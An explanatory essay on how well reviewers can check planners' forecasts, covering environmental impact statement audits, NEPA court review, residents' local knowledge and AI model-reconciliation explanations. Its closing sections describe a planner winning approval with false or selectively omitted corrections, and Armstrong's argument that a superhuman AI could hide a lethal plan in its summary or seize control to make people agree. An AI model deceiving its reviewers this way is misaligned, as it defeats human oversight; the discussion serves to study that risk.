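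The Uinta Basin Railway, the subject of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), went through the usual steps of environmental review. In 2020 seven Utah counties asked the federal Surface Transportation Board to approve the 88-mile line, which would carry crude oil out of the basin. The Board published a draft environmental impact statement that October, held six public meetings and collected more than 1,900 comments. Its final statement, published in August 2021, was more than 3,600 pages long. The Board approved the line that December, concluding that the economic and transport benefits outweighed the environmental harm.

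The Board could have approved the line whatever the statement predicted, because NEPA requires an agency to report environmental effects but lets it decide how much weight to give them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews and comments on other agencies' projects, and residents can comment too. Opponents can ask a court to overturn the approval, and of these outside checks, only the court can stop a project.

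White House rules issued in 1978 let a private proponent supply information and pay for the impact statement, but the agency or a contractor it chose had to write it. The forecaster was still sometimes the proponent, because agencies proposed many projects themselves. The Army Corps of Engineers, for example, both proposed dams and predicted their effects. Congress amended the law in 2023, and the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* now requires agencies to set up procedures that let a proponent write the statement itself. The agency must supervise the work, "independently evaluate" the document, and take responsibility for its contents.

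In England the developer writes the forecast, usually with paid consultants. The local planning authority, often a district or city council, decides whether a project needs an assessment. It consults the public and specialist bodies such as the Environment Agency, and can demand more information. It then grants or refuses permission. It can attach conditions, but Tinker et al. (2005) stress that these need monitoring and enforcement to have any effect. Because the council can refuse permission, its opinion of the forecast has much more force than an EPA comment. But it still has to judge a forecast by a developer who knows the project better and wants it approved.

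### Forecasts too vague to be wrong

In *Forecasts and environmental decisionmaking* (1987), Culhane, Friesema and Beecher audited the environmental impact statements for 29 American projects, including highways, dams, housing and a nuclear reactor. The statements contained 1,105 forecasts. Fewer than a quarter of the forecasts included any numbers, and only one included a numerical probability. Effects were explicitly described as insignificant about seven times as often as they were described as moderate or high.

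The researchers then compared 239 predicted effects with agency records, measurements and what people who knew the projects told them.

| What happened | Effects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the forecast, or arguably so | 69 | 29% |
| Within the range of a vague forecast | 64 | 27% |
| Forecast obvious, not yet due, or of no effect and none was clear | 21 | 9% |
| Wrong size, no clear effect, disputed or otherwise doubtful | 65 | 27% |
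| Inconsistent with the forecast, or a harm that it missed or badly understated | 20 | 8% |

Few of the forecasts were plainly wrong. Fewer than a third were clearly right, and almost as many avoided being wrong only because they were vague. For example, the impact statement for a housing development in St Paul, Minnesota, predicted that local schools would have enough room for the children who moved in. Enrolment was falling, so the forecast would have held for almost any number of new pupils.

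A vague forecast can be enough for the decision. St Paul needed to know that the schools would not overflow, not how many pupils would come. But suppose the reservoir engineers had written that there was "some risk" the reservoir would not refill by the end of June. This would be true if the risk were 30%, when the council should approve the two-metre plan, or 50%, when it should reject it. The council couldn't find a mistake in the forecast, however much it knew about rivers, because the engineers hadn't committed to either figure.

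The Corps made a much more accurate forecast for a reservoir at Paint Creek in Ohio. Its statement predicted that the water would separate into layers in the warm months, with a surface layer 10 to 20 feet deep and no oxygen near the bottom. Regular measurements confirmed this, although the surface layer was usually closer to 10 feet. A reviewer could have compared the forecast with conditions in other warm reservoirs beforehand, and anyone with a thermometer and an oxygen meter could check it afterwards.

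Reviewers could have questioned some of the failed forecasts without much expertise. The impact statement for a housing estate beside a police firing range in Virginia claimed "there is no possibility that projectiles would overshoot the range". In April 1983 stray bullets hit several houses and gardens. A reviewer who knew nothing about ballistics could have asked what justified such certainty.

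In another case, a better-informed reviewer might not have helped. The Corps deepened a harbour channel in Massachusetts so that larger tankers could use it, and the main economic justification was savings on shipping. But the number of deep-draught ships fell from 30 to 50 a year to 15 to 25, because the power station that received most of them closed. A reviewer with the Corps's model of shipping would have made the same mistake. Avoiding it required a forecast of energy policy, which couldn't be made from dredging or shipping records.

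Forecasts of controversial effects had the worst average accuracy, and none was rated "close", the top rating. Opponents may have picked out effects that were hard to predict, or proponents may have been least candid about them. Either way, forecasts were least accurate where reviewers were most likely to need them. Promises to reduce harm were the most accurate, with 22 of 35 rated close. This makes sense, since someone who promises to monitor blasting in a harbour controls whether the monitoring happens.

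### Underestimates and overestimates

The American errors did not all favour the projects. Effects were smaller than forecast in 25 cases and larger in 10. Economic forecasts often predicted benefits, so a smaller effect could be bad news, but even without those forecasts, effects were smaller in 16 cases and larger in 5. Some forecasters deliberately assumed the worst when they lacked information, which may partly explain why more effects were smaller than forecast.

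*Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia* (Buckley, 1991) reports the first national-scale audit of these predictions. The audit covered 181 statements, according to *Who's Assessing the Assessments*, an article in the trade magazine Canadian Consulting Engineer. Among the predictions specific enough to test scientifically, average accuracy was 44%, with a standard error of 5 points.

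The 44% measures how close the predictions came to the size of the actual effects, not how many came true. Predictions averaged 33% where the harm was worse than expected and 53% where it was as expected or milder. If accuracy is the smaller figure divided by the larger, a score of 33% means the effect was three times as large as predicted. Any predictions that were exactly right raise the second average, and the two averages don't measure how often forecasters underestimated harm. But they suggest that underestimates, when they occurred, were large.

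*Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (Wood, Dipper and Jones, 2000) used site visits, interviews and documents to examine 865 predictions for 28 projects in Britain. It could check 488 of them, of which 383 (about 79%) were accurate or nearly so and 105 were inaccurate. Only six effects had gone unpredicted.

That is a good record for the checkable predictions, but 377 others were too vague, referred to effects that depended on time, or lacked data. Overall accuracy would be 44% if all of those were wrong and 88% if all were right. The checkable predictions may also be atypical. Noise beside a road is easier to measure than the number of newts in a ditch, and may also be easier to predict.

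All 28 projects had received planning permission. Because of the optimizer's curse, an audit of approved projects should find somewhat more harms underestimated than overestimated, even if every proponent forecast honestly. To separate this effect from deliberate optimism, researchers would need to compare forecasts with results for projects that agencies rejected, but those projects produced no results.

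### Effects that nobody measured

Lack of data was as serious a problem in the other audits. Culhane and colleagues could get adequate numerical data on only 53% of the 239 effects, and had just nine numerical datasets on plants and animals. *Environmental auditing* (1992), a study of artificial waterways in Western Australia, reported encouraging accuracy, but many predictions had not been monitored. Lincoln Smith wrote in *Environmental impact assessment* (1991) that scientists usually had to make predictions about life in rivers, lakes and the sea without anyone testing them later.

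Missing measurements also make it hard to trust the low counts of surprises. Culhane and colleagues found just three effects that nobody had anticipated, and two of those were minor benefits. In the third, dredging in Tacoma harbour stirred up toxic material. This came to light only because later studies showed that the sediment was toxic, and without them the audit would have counted no unanticipated harms.

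Even a well-checked prediction may not cover what a reviewer needs to know. *A retrospective view of the quality of the fauna component* reports that ten years of monitoring at the Olympic Dam mine in South Australia showed that the original impact statement had confirmed or predicted more than 95% of the amphibian, reptile and bird species recorded there. Its predictions for mammals were less accurate. The statement was good at identifying which animals live at the site, but a reviewer also has to know how the mine would affect them, and a list of species doesn't show that.

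These audits are old, and forecasters now have satellite images and far more computing power. Better software could have improved the forecasts a great deal since 2000, but a council can't assume that without results. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, by the Environment Institute of Australia and New Zealand, a professional body, still refers to only "a handful of studies" that tried to verify predictions. Canada's Environmental Assessment Act of 1992, since replaced, provided for follow-up programmes. Designing one involved working out how to verify the predictions and measure whether steps to limit harm had worked, as Storey explains in *Towards increasing the utility of follow-up in Canadian EA*.

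### Does review make the forecasts better?

The large audits compared published forecasts with results. They did not compare the proponent's first version with the reviewed version, so they can't show how many errors reviewers had corrected. They also did not systematically compare proponents' forecasts with independent bodies' forecasts for the same projects, which would be the most useful evidence on whether an agency's weaker model adds anything.

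Culhane and colleagues came across one case in which an EPA reviewer predicted a harmful effect of a Corps project, the Corps flatly denied it, and the effect occurred. So an outside reviewer can sometimes foresee something that the planner gets wrong. But one case doesn't show how often EPA reviewers were right, because nobody counted their predicted harms that never occurred.

Other evidence is about whether review is worthwhile, a broader question than whether it improves prediction. Jones, Wood and Dipper studied 40 British cases in *Environmental assessment in the UK planning process*. Performance was mixed, but the people involved overwhelmingly thought assessment had been beneficial. In the United States, the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Agencies Narrowed NEPA Requirements* (2026) refers to many instances in which information about designs and alternatives affected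 agencies' decisions. Neither finding comes from a comparison with similar unreviewed projects, and the British participants might have been inclined to think the assessments useful because they had spent so long on them.

Assessment can probably improve projects even when the forecasts are mediocre. Culhane describes three accounts of how NEPA might have changed American agencies: by bringing scientific prediction into their decisions, by bringing in staff who care about the environment, or by exposing the decisions to outsiders. The audits are mainly evidence about the first account. For example, an engineer who has to publish a prediction about a road's effect on a wetland might move the road first. The final statement would then correctly predict little harm, and an auditor would see an accurate forecast but not the change of route.

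It is hard to learn about reviewers' models from the record because the audits mostly test the forecasters' models, and reviewers seldom write down predictions of their own that anyone could score. When an agency approves a project that turns out badly, it may have lacked a fact, misunderstood the causes, or foreseen the harm and accepted it for the sake of jobs, which NEPA permits. A wrong forecast may also have made no difference to the decision.

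The record nevertheless suggests that planners, not just reviewers, often don't know what a plan will do. Proponents and agencies with specialists, site surveys and years to work often produced forecasts that were vague or badly wrong. A reviewer with an equally good model would have shared many of those errors. To improve on the forecasts, the reviewer would have had to know something the forecaster didn't, or simply insist on a number.

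### Reviewers of reviewers

American courts have to decide how closely to examine forecasts that agencies have accepted. In the railway case, an appeals court had overturned the Board's approval, holding that the Board should have analysed more fully the effects of extra oil drilling in Utah and extra refining on the Gulf Coast. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0 on 29 May 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. Five justices joined the main opinion, and the other three agreed with the result for narrower reasons.

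Under the main opinion, courts must give agencies "substantial deference" over what an impact statement covers and in how much detail. They must be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions or scientific judgements. A judge should ask whether the agency's decision was reasonable and reasonably explained, and should not substitute their own forecast. Even if the statement is deficient, a court need not overturn the approval unless there is reason to believe that the agency might have rejected the project with a fuller statement.

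Much of this is sensible for a reviewer with a weak model. Judges know less about railways and rivers than the agencies do, and a mistake that couldn't have changed the decision is a poor reason to start again. A court can still notice that an agency has failed to explain itself. But a reasonable explanation can still rest on a false prediction, and a court that follows this approach will rarely find out. If the proponent wrote the statement, the agency is the only reviewer expected to test the predictions closely.

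The Court also held that the Board need not consider the effects of drilling and refining, because these were separate projects that it had no power to regulate. The Court accepted that such effects may be "factually foreseeable" and still fall outside the statement. The law leaves them out because of who is responsible for them, not because they are unpredictable. The Board had estimated how many oil wells the railway might encourage. A statement could therefore be correct about every effect of the track and still leave out most of what building it would change.

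Lawyers disagree about how much the decision changed the law. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the decision clarified the old standards, modified them or announced new ones. *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law* points out that environmental plaintiffs have lost all eighteen NEPA cases the Supreme Court has decided. Some lower courts, however, had been much stricter with agencies.

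The justices in the majority thought that strict review had delayed or killed useful projects, including wind and solar farms, and had encouraged agencies to write longer and longer impact statements. Congress had already limited the statements in 2023 to 150 pages, or 300 for an extraordinarily complex project, not counting appendices. Agencies normally have two years to finish, and a project's sponsor can go to court if they miss the deadline. When deciding how much review a project needs, an agency doesn't have to do new research unless the research is essential to a reasoned choice and its cost and delay are reasonable.

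Shorter statements needn't be less accurate, because many of the forecasts that Culhane and colleagues read could have been cut without any loss to reviewers. The deadlines and the limits on research are more likely to matter when the agency lacks a fact that only a season of fieldwork would supply. Another law lets proponents pay a fee for a faster review. According to PolicyRisk's *Project Sponsor Opt-in Fees for Environmental Reviews* (2026), the agency must then complete one of the shorter assessments within 180 days, which in most places is too short to observe a river in every season.

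The common rules for all agencies are gone too. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality rescinded them in February 2025 and confirmed this in a final rule in January 2026, the National Law Review reports. The council told agencies to write their own procedures. By June 2026, more than 60 agencies and departments had done so or were doing so, according to the White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026). The proponents of a pipeline and a forest road may now face quite different checks on their forecasts.

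Congress has considered amending NEPA again. Goldberg Segalla's *Environmental Policy in Transition* (2026) reports that the House passed the SPEED Act, which would do so, by 221 votes to 196 in December 2025, and that the Senate was still considering it in mid-2026. A separate bill would end the EPA's duty to review and comment on federal construction projects that already go through NEPA. It passed a House subcommittee by 12 votes to 10, according to Tiber Creek Group (2025), a lobbying firm. If it became law, agencies could lose the kind of outside reviewer that was right about the Corps project.

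## When do the people affected know more than the planner?

Residents who comment on a plan usually know far less engineering than its designers, but one of them may know a fact that determines whether the plan should be rejected. For example, someone who fishes below the dam might have noticed water running past the gate when it is shut. That leak is reason enough to reject the two-metre plan, but the angler couldn't have worked this out and may not realise the leak matters until somebody asks.

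### Knowledge of time and place

The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), based his case against central economic planning largely on knowledge of passing circumstances, such as a machine standing idle or a ship about to sail half empty. He accepted that well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but argued that people also need to know about these circumstances, and that almost everyone knows some that nobody else does.

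Hayek argued that planners can't get around this by collecting statistics. Compiling statistics means lumping together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter for a particular decision. A national register that lists the dam as having "four working gates" would omit the leak.

Hayek concluded that planners must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot", who can learn what he needs about the rest of the economy from prices. Prices work as a very coarse model of events elsewhere. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it. They don't have to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

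But prices can leave out harm to third parties. J. Bradford DeLong's *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999) recounts how Hayek's opponents, led by Oskar Lange, argued that planners could allow for such effects in a way markets could not. DeLong thinks Hayek clearly won the wider argument about central planning, but Lange's objection is serious for someone reviewing a plan. The council can't tell from the price of water that a surge could go through the village downstream. The man on the spot also knows only part of the situation. The angler knows about the gate and the villagers know how high the river can rise before it enters their houses, but somebody still has to put these facts together.

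### Forests and fields

The political scientist James C. Scott made a similar argument about governments in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He argued that officials simplify the places they govern so that they can measure and control them, and so discard practical knowledge that residents have built up over generations.

Scott's opening example is German forestry, which he retells in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for Cato Unbound. In the eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony sorted the trees in sample plots into five sizes, estimated the timber in each, and calculated how much they could cut each year. They later replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of spruce or pine, all the same age, and cleared the undergrowth. Yields were steady and costs were low for nearly a century. Then growth fell steeply, because the new forest had used up the soil the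 old one had built. Disease and storms also did more damage to the uniform stands.

Villagers had used the old forest for fodder, thatch and medicines, so they could have told the foresters at once some of what the plan would destroy. Scott doesn't claim they foresaw the exhaustion of the soil.

Scott's account of West African farming is better evidence that local people can predict what works. Farmers there cleared a plot by cutting and burning the brush, planted several crops together among the stumps, and moved on after a few years. They barely broke the surface of the soil, which colonial officials put down to ignorance or laziness. The officials wanted permanent fields, preferably with a single crop. Later experiments showed that burning brush on the plot killed pests and fertilized the crop, while shallow cultivation protected the soil from heavy rain. The farmers could have learned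 that both practices worked by watching their harvests, without any theory of soil chemistry. But the system needed plenty of land, and Scott acknowledges that these farmers could damage their surroundings and had so far avoided it because there were few of them.

DeLong asks why Scott didn't begin with England's agricultural revolution, in which systematic experiments taught people how to rotate crops and feed the soil. This is a strong objection if Scott's book is taken as evidence that residents usually know better than experts, since he chose his main cases because they failed. Scott blamed the worst disasters on overconfident planners with the power to ignore objections, as Understanding Society's *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) explains, and his cases better support this narrower claim.

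### Sheep on the Cumbrian fells

After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. In May, government scientists found lamb there with 50% more caesium than the safety limit. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of the county for three weeks.

Officials expected the caesium to become harmless quickly because clay soils bind it, which keeps it out of the grass. But the fells have acid, peaty soils, where plants keep absorbing it. Researchers reported in 2000 that the time caesium levels in plants, water and young fish took to halve had lengthened from 1–4 years to 6–30 years, according to edie's *Chernobyl fall-out will affect Europe for far longer than expected*. grough's *Chernobyl lamb ban still in force 21 years on* reported that nine Cumbrian farms were still under restriction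 in 2007. The Food Standards Agency lifted the last controls in England and Wales in June 2012 because it judged them disproportionate to a very low risk.

The sociologist Brian Wynne studied the farmers' dealings with the scientists in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992). In one experiment, scientists tested a caesium-binding clay by spreading it on fenced plots and keeping sheep there. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open fell would lose condition when fenced in, which would spoil the comparison. The scientists later abandoned the experiment. Many farmers also suspected that some of the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, while officials at first blamed Chernobyl for all of it. By Wynne's account, officials later attributed only about half to Chernobyl and the rest to older sources, including weapons tests and a 1957 fire at Sellafield.

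So the farmers understood sheep better than the scientists did, and they were right to ask about Sellafield. But they couldn't work out from their knowledge of the fells how long the caesium would last. The Country Landowners' Association even made a mistake like the government's when it relied on a study of silty soil in the United States to claim that the soil could lose caesium only through erosion. The government replied in Parliament that the study didn't apply to upland peat (Hansard, 1988). Correcting both mistakes required measurements of caesium in the right kind of soil.

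### Whales under the ice

In the late 1970s, biologists estimated that fewer than 1,000 bowhead whales remained in the population that migrates past northern Alaska. The International Whaling Commission responded in 1977 with a moratorium on hunting them (Anchorage Daily News, 2022). According to *What Tradition Teaches*, local Iñupiat hunters put the number at 7,000 and disputed the scientists' belief that the whales couldn't swim under offshore ice.

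Observers on the ice could count only the whales that surfaced within sight. Craig George, a biologist who worked on the census for decades, told Alaska Public Media in *To get count on bowhead whales, North Slope scientists head out onto* (2019) that scientists hadn't known whales could swim under heavy ice or would pass too far offshore to be seen. They learned this from the whalers and confirmed it with underwater microphones (hydrophones). North Slope Borough's *Acoustic Data Collection During the Ice-Based Census* describes how, from 1984, they used hydrophones to estimate what share of the whales passed more than four kilometres out. According to the borough's *Bowhead Migration Under the Ice*, once the commission accepted corrections for unseen whales, the estimates roughly doubled and the commission raised the hunting quota.

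*What Tradition Teaches* treats a 1991 estimate of 8,000 whales as confirmation of the hunters' knowledge, but the population had been growing. The borough's *Ice-Based Census* gives 10,470 whales for 2001 and annual growth of 3.4%, which implies about 4,700 whales in 1977. The borough's range for growth is 1.7% to 5%, and the 1977 figure would be about 7,000 at the lower rate and 3,200 at the higher. The hunters probably overestimated the population, but the biologists' error was much larger.

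The whalers wanted to keep hunting, so they had an obvious interest in a high count. But the commission didn't have to trust them, because anyone with a hydrophone could check whether there were whales under the ice.

### What people eat

Residents also know details of their own habits that planners tend to replace with averages. Jason Corburn's book *Street Science*, reviewed by Julie Sze (2005), describes an example from the Greenpoint and Williamsburg districts of Brooklyn. The Environmental Protection Agency was estimating residents' intake of toxic material and had assumed that they ate a typical urban diet. Residents pointed out that some families regularly ate fish from the polluted East River. A community group interviewed the anglers about how much they caught and ate, and the agency added the fish to its assessment.

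The interviews corrected the agency's picture of what people ate, but didn't measure whether the fish had made anyone ill. The difference matters because a planner can be wrong about a habit and still reach the right verdict. A standard way to estimate exposure to a contaminant in food is:

daily dose = concentration in the food × amount eaten per day ÷ body weight

Residents can supply the last two quantities, but somebody has to measure the first in a laboratory. *Then and now* describes a New Orleans study that did both. People in a Vietnamese community there weighed less than the standard calculation assumed and ate far more seafood. They ate more than three times as much shrimp as an American at the 90th percentile. Both facts raised the estimated dose, but the researchers still concluded that the seafood was safe.

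People may also know how a plan would change their behaviour. At Akwesasne, a Mohawk community on the border between New York State and Canada, health officials advised against eating local fish because it contained toxic chemicals called PCBs. Residents told interviewers that giving up fishing had disrupted their culture and worsened diet-related illness, according to *Social Science Collaboration with Environmental Health*. The authorities then issued new advice that warned against certain species and places and explained how to eat other fish safely. The first advice may have been right about PCBs, but it didn't account for what people would eat instead.

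### When local beliefs are wrong

People can misjudge their own reactions, though. In 2006 Stockholm tried charging drivers to enter the city centre. The drivers knew their own journeys better than any planner did, but they had never faced the charge. Most residents opposed it beforehand, and many doubted it would reduce traffic. During the trial, traffic into and out of the centre fell by about a fifth, and the city's voters then narrowly approved a permanent charge.

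Residents' judgments are even less reliable when the harm comes from a cause they can't observe. In the 1990s, many women on Long Island, near New York City, believed that pesticides and other chemicals caused the area's high rate of breast cancer. Congress ordered an investigation. In 2002 its main study found no higher risk among women with more PCBs or traces of the pesticide DDT in their blood, although it found a modest association with another group of pollutants. The women knew how many of their neighbours had cancer, which was a good reason to investigate, but they couldn't work out the cause from that.

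Long experience doesn't help if nothing in it reveals the danger. From the 1970s, aid agencies and the government of Bangladesh promoted millions of wells so that villagers could stop drinking water full of germs. Many of the wells drew up arsenic, which has no taste or colour and takes years to cause visible illness. Villagers drank the water every day without detecting the arsenic, and the planners hadn't tested for it. Scientists first confirmed the contamination in 1993. At a meeting before the drilling, villagers could have agreed on where they wanted the wells and who would maintain them, but they couldn't have warned anyone about the arsenic.

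Residents' knowledge of their own interests bears on what each outcome is worth, as well as how likely it is. A villager can say better than an engineer how bad it would be to lose a garden or move an elderly parent out of a flooded house. But the villager has a reason to exaggerate the loss if doing so might stop the plan or bring more compensation. A reviewer can check a claim that a gate leaks by inspecting the gate, but can't check how much someone values a garden that way.

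### Does consulting residents improve decisions?

The broadest evidence comes from Thomas Beierle's *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions*, which draws on 239 published case studies of people taking part in American environmental decisions. Researchers read each case and coded it for more than 100 features. In most cases they found evidence that participants had improved the decision compared with the status quo and had contributed new information, ideas or analysis.

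This makes it hard to argue that public involvement generally lowers the quality of decisions, but it is weaker evidence that participants predict well. The coders relied on what the case studies reported, and people may be more likely to write up a process that went well (Beierle devoted an appendix to possible bias). "Stakeholders" can also include companies and campaign groups with their own scientists. Auditors have counted how often the forecasts in environmental impact statements came true, but nobody has done the same for residents' predictions across a large set of plans.

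### Once planners can collect local facts cheaply

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig (2025) argue that AI could remove much of the advantage Hayek described. It can turn local know-how into data that a company can copy and send to headquarters, and it lets headquarters process far more data at once. They point to Walmart, which linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987. Managers at headquarters could see what each shop was selling and decided what it should stock.

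Their model has a headquarters and two local managers. If the managers' knowledge can't be transferred, it is more efficient to leave the local assets in their hands, as Hayek would have said. If it can, central control is certainly better when

λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the factor by which the value of a manager's extra effort rises when headquarters runs both branches together, and α is the share of that value the manager could achieve without headquarters. If α is 0.2, coordination has to raise the value by more than 60%. The model is about who should control a business, so it doesn't show that headquarters would foresee the effects of an unfamiliar plan.

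Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI systems may handle rare situations and unusual preferences poorly, though they expect these gaps to shrink. Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could also bring knowledge to local people, since much of a company's hard-to-transfer expertise is at headquarters. The angler, for example, could ask an AI system how a leaking gate affects the reservoir's chance of refilling. The economist Daron Acemoglu is more sceptical about centralisation. In Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work?*, he takes Hayek to imply that even an all-powerful language model couldn't handle knowledge that never enters statistics.

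Sensors and cheap AI would help with many facts about a place. A flow meter below the dam would detect the leak without the angler's help. It is harder to record how people will respond to a new plan, because they haven't responded yet and may change what they do once they know how the planner uses the data. Scott's example is a French tax on doors and windows, which officials could count from the street to estimate the size of a house. Peasants began to build houses with as few openings as possible, which made the count a worse guide to size and harmed their health for more than a century.

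Planners also have to know what data to collect. In Alaska, more observers on the ice would have produced better data about the whales that surfaced within sight, but would still have missed the rest. Whalers told scientists that those other whales were there, and scientists later detected them with hydrophones.

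## Do a planner's explanations help a weaker reviewer?

The whalers corrected the biologists' model with one fact, that bowheads can swim under heavy ice. A planner can do the same for a reviewer by explaining the plan. The explanation only needs to include facts that the reviewer doesn't know and that would change the verdict. But the planner usually wants approval, and can get it with an explanation from which the reviewer learns nothing true.

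### Correcting the reviewer's model

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, gave this idea an exact form. The planner has a model of the world, a plan that is the cheapest one according to that model, and an estimate of the reviewer's model, in which the plan doesn't look the cheapest. An explanation is a set of corrections to the reviewer's model, and every correction has to agree with the planner's model. The explanation is complete if, in the corrected model,

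cost of the plan = lowest cost of any plan

Model reconciliation means finding such a set of corrections, preferably the smallest.

Suppose the council can only approve the two-metre plan or leave the reservoir alone at a cost of £1.2 million a year. The council disagrees with the engineers about three things. It thinks the plan would leave a 9% yearly chance of a flood, while the engineers say 4%. It thinks the reservoir has a 50% chance of not refilling, because it doesn't know that the engineers have cut the chance to 30% by repairing the leaking gate. It also thinks the gates have diesel motors, when they are electric.

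| Corrections | Flood losses | Shortage losses | Total for the plan | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0.9m | £1.0m | £1.9m | Reject |
| Floods only | £0.4m | £1.0m | £1.4m | Reject |
| Gate only | £0.9m | £0.6m | £1.5m | Reject |
| Floods and gate | £0.4m | £0.6m | £1.0m | Approve |

The smallest complete explanation has two corrections, and the engineers can leave out the motors.

A small explanation may stop working when the reviewer learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may fall over. Its plan for moving a block is to pick it up, tuck in the arm, drive and put the block down. Someone who doesn't know about the danger will think the tucking is a wasted step. One correction, "driving requires a tucked arm", is enough to justify it. But suppose the person later learns that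 driving also requires a lowered torso, without learning that tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. The plan now seems to be missing a step. Explaining instead that "driving requires a lowered torso" and "tucking the arm lowers the torso" avoids this problem. With those two corrections, the plan remains the best one whatever else the person learns from the robot's model.

In computer tests, the researchers randomly removed parts of a planning model to imitate a less informed person. When the reduced model differed from the planner's in ten ways, two or three corrections were enough to explain the plan in block-stacking problems, and one or two in planetary rover problems. In a delivery problem with five differences, the planner had to explain four or all five. Finding the smallest sufficient set of corrections took nearly two hours for the slowest block-stacking problem.

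The method requires the planner to know the reviewer's model, which it rarely does. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a variant that looks for one explanation to suit several models the reviewer might have. Chakraborti and colleagues also assume that the reviewer is as good at searching as the planner, because the reviewer has to see that no other plan is better in the corrected model. The method can therefore supply missing facts and correct a weaker model, but it can't make up for a weaker ability to search.

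The mathematics gives every correction equal weight, so the table counts the corrections about floods and the gate as one entry each, though the council would find the one about floods much harder to understand. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), there can be several smallest explanations, and users value some more than others even when they are formally equivalent.

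### Do people understand the corrections?

In a second paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested these explanations on people. The setting was a damaged building where a robot had current information about which passages the damage had blocked or opened, while its human commander had an old map.

In the first study, 22 people played the robot and explained its routes by marking changes on the commander's map. Most of those who only had to show that a route was correct and optimal marked every difference. When the researchers also asked for as little information as possible, most people gave the smallest complete explanation. So the formal definition is close to what people do when they have to be brief. But participants were more confident that the map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written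 notes.

In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each of 12 routes was the best possible or merely usable. They gained 50 points for a correct verdict, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Those who asked for explanations were usually right. Some explanations showed only that a route was usable, and people mostly noticed that these didn't prove it was the best. Most participants also said their trust in the robot had grown.

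This is good evidence that people can use true corrections about a map. We learn less about whether they were wise to trust the robot, because it never lied or proposed an impossible route. The commanders also lacked only facts, and could compare the routes themselves once they knew where the rubble was.

Researchers have since used language models to find the mismatch through conversation. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built for a robot arm on a wheelchair. If the user asks why the arm can't pick up the greenish cup, a language model checks whether the robot knows about such cups, whether it has located one in the room, and whether something else must happen first. The system doesn't need a full model of the user, because the question shows what the user expects.

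Users of Besch and colleagues' system can also correct the robot. If the robot says it can't open the microwave because it is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the system changes the robot's record. Users can correct facts about the scene this way, but they can't teach the robot new skills or kinds of object. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a similar exchange in both directions. Reviewers also need a way to correct the planner, because in the original method only the planner makes corrections. If the engineers are wrong about the gate and the angler is right, a successful explanation makes the council wrong as well.

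### False and selective corrections

The rule that every correction must agree with the planner's model keeps explanations honest, but a planner need not follow it. Chakraborti and colleagues noted in 2017 that a planner without this rule could deceive people with explanations it knew to be false.

*Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) shows why a planner might be tempted to give a false explanation. A rescuer takes a roundabout route because rubble blocks the direct one, and a teammate with the old map asks why. An honest explanation has to mention every pile of rubble. The rescuer could more quickly say that a certain door is blocked, which is false but would make the route look right to the teammate.

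They asked 147 people online whether such a lie was acceptable. Opinion was divided, but people were more tolerant of lying to a robot, which about 60% approved of. The survey didn't measure how often anyone would believe the lie. The example still shows the problem for a reviewer, because the updated map makes the route look best whether the correction is true or false. The reviewer can find out whether it is true only by checking the door.

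The engineers could do the same with the council in the table. They could replace their two true corrections with a false one, that the reservoir has only a 10% chance of not refilling. The council would then calculate the plan's expected loss as £0.9m + £0.2m = £1.1m and approve it.

The engineers could also mislead the council without saying anything false. Suppose the gate still leaks, which makes the plan worse than doing nothing, and the council doesn't know about the leak. The engineers can then win approval by correcting only the council's mistake about floods. Engineers who care only about floods could believe they had explained the plan properly.

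The two kinds of explanation in the Fetch example suggest that the council would do better to ask "Do you know anything else that would change our decision?" than "Why is this plan good?" The engineers can answer the second question with just enough explanation to win approval, while the first requires them to mention the leak or lie about it. The council still can't be sure of an honest answer, but a direct lie is easier to punish later than an omission.

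### Armstrong's argument about summaries

In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong (2012) argued that explanation was the main difficulty with Karnofsky's proposal for an AI that recommends plans and leaves people to carry them out. Armstrong assumed the AI would be far more intelligent than people. If its best plan would kill everyone, the plan would list steps such as funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician, with no mention of the deaths. People would have to rely on the AI's summary of where those steps led, so Armstrong called the ability to summarise "nearly the entirety of the problem".

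The designers would therefore have to tell the AI what makes a summary good. If they defined a good summary as one that people in the future would agree with, a plan to take over the world and alter people's minds until they agreed would score very well. If they defined it without referring to anyone's reaction, they might leave out something important, such as human autonomy, and the AI would sacrifice it.

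The designers also couldn't show people several summaries and have them pick the best, because people wouldn't know what the summaries were describing. They could train the AI on small problems that people understand, but that wouldn't guarantee accurate summaries of plans affecting the whole future. Armstrong thought spot checks would help a little.
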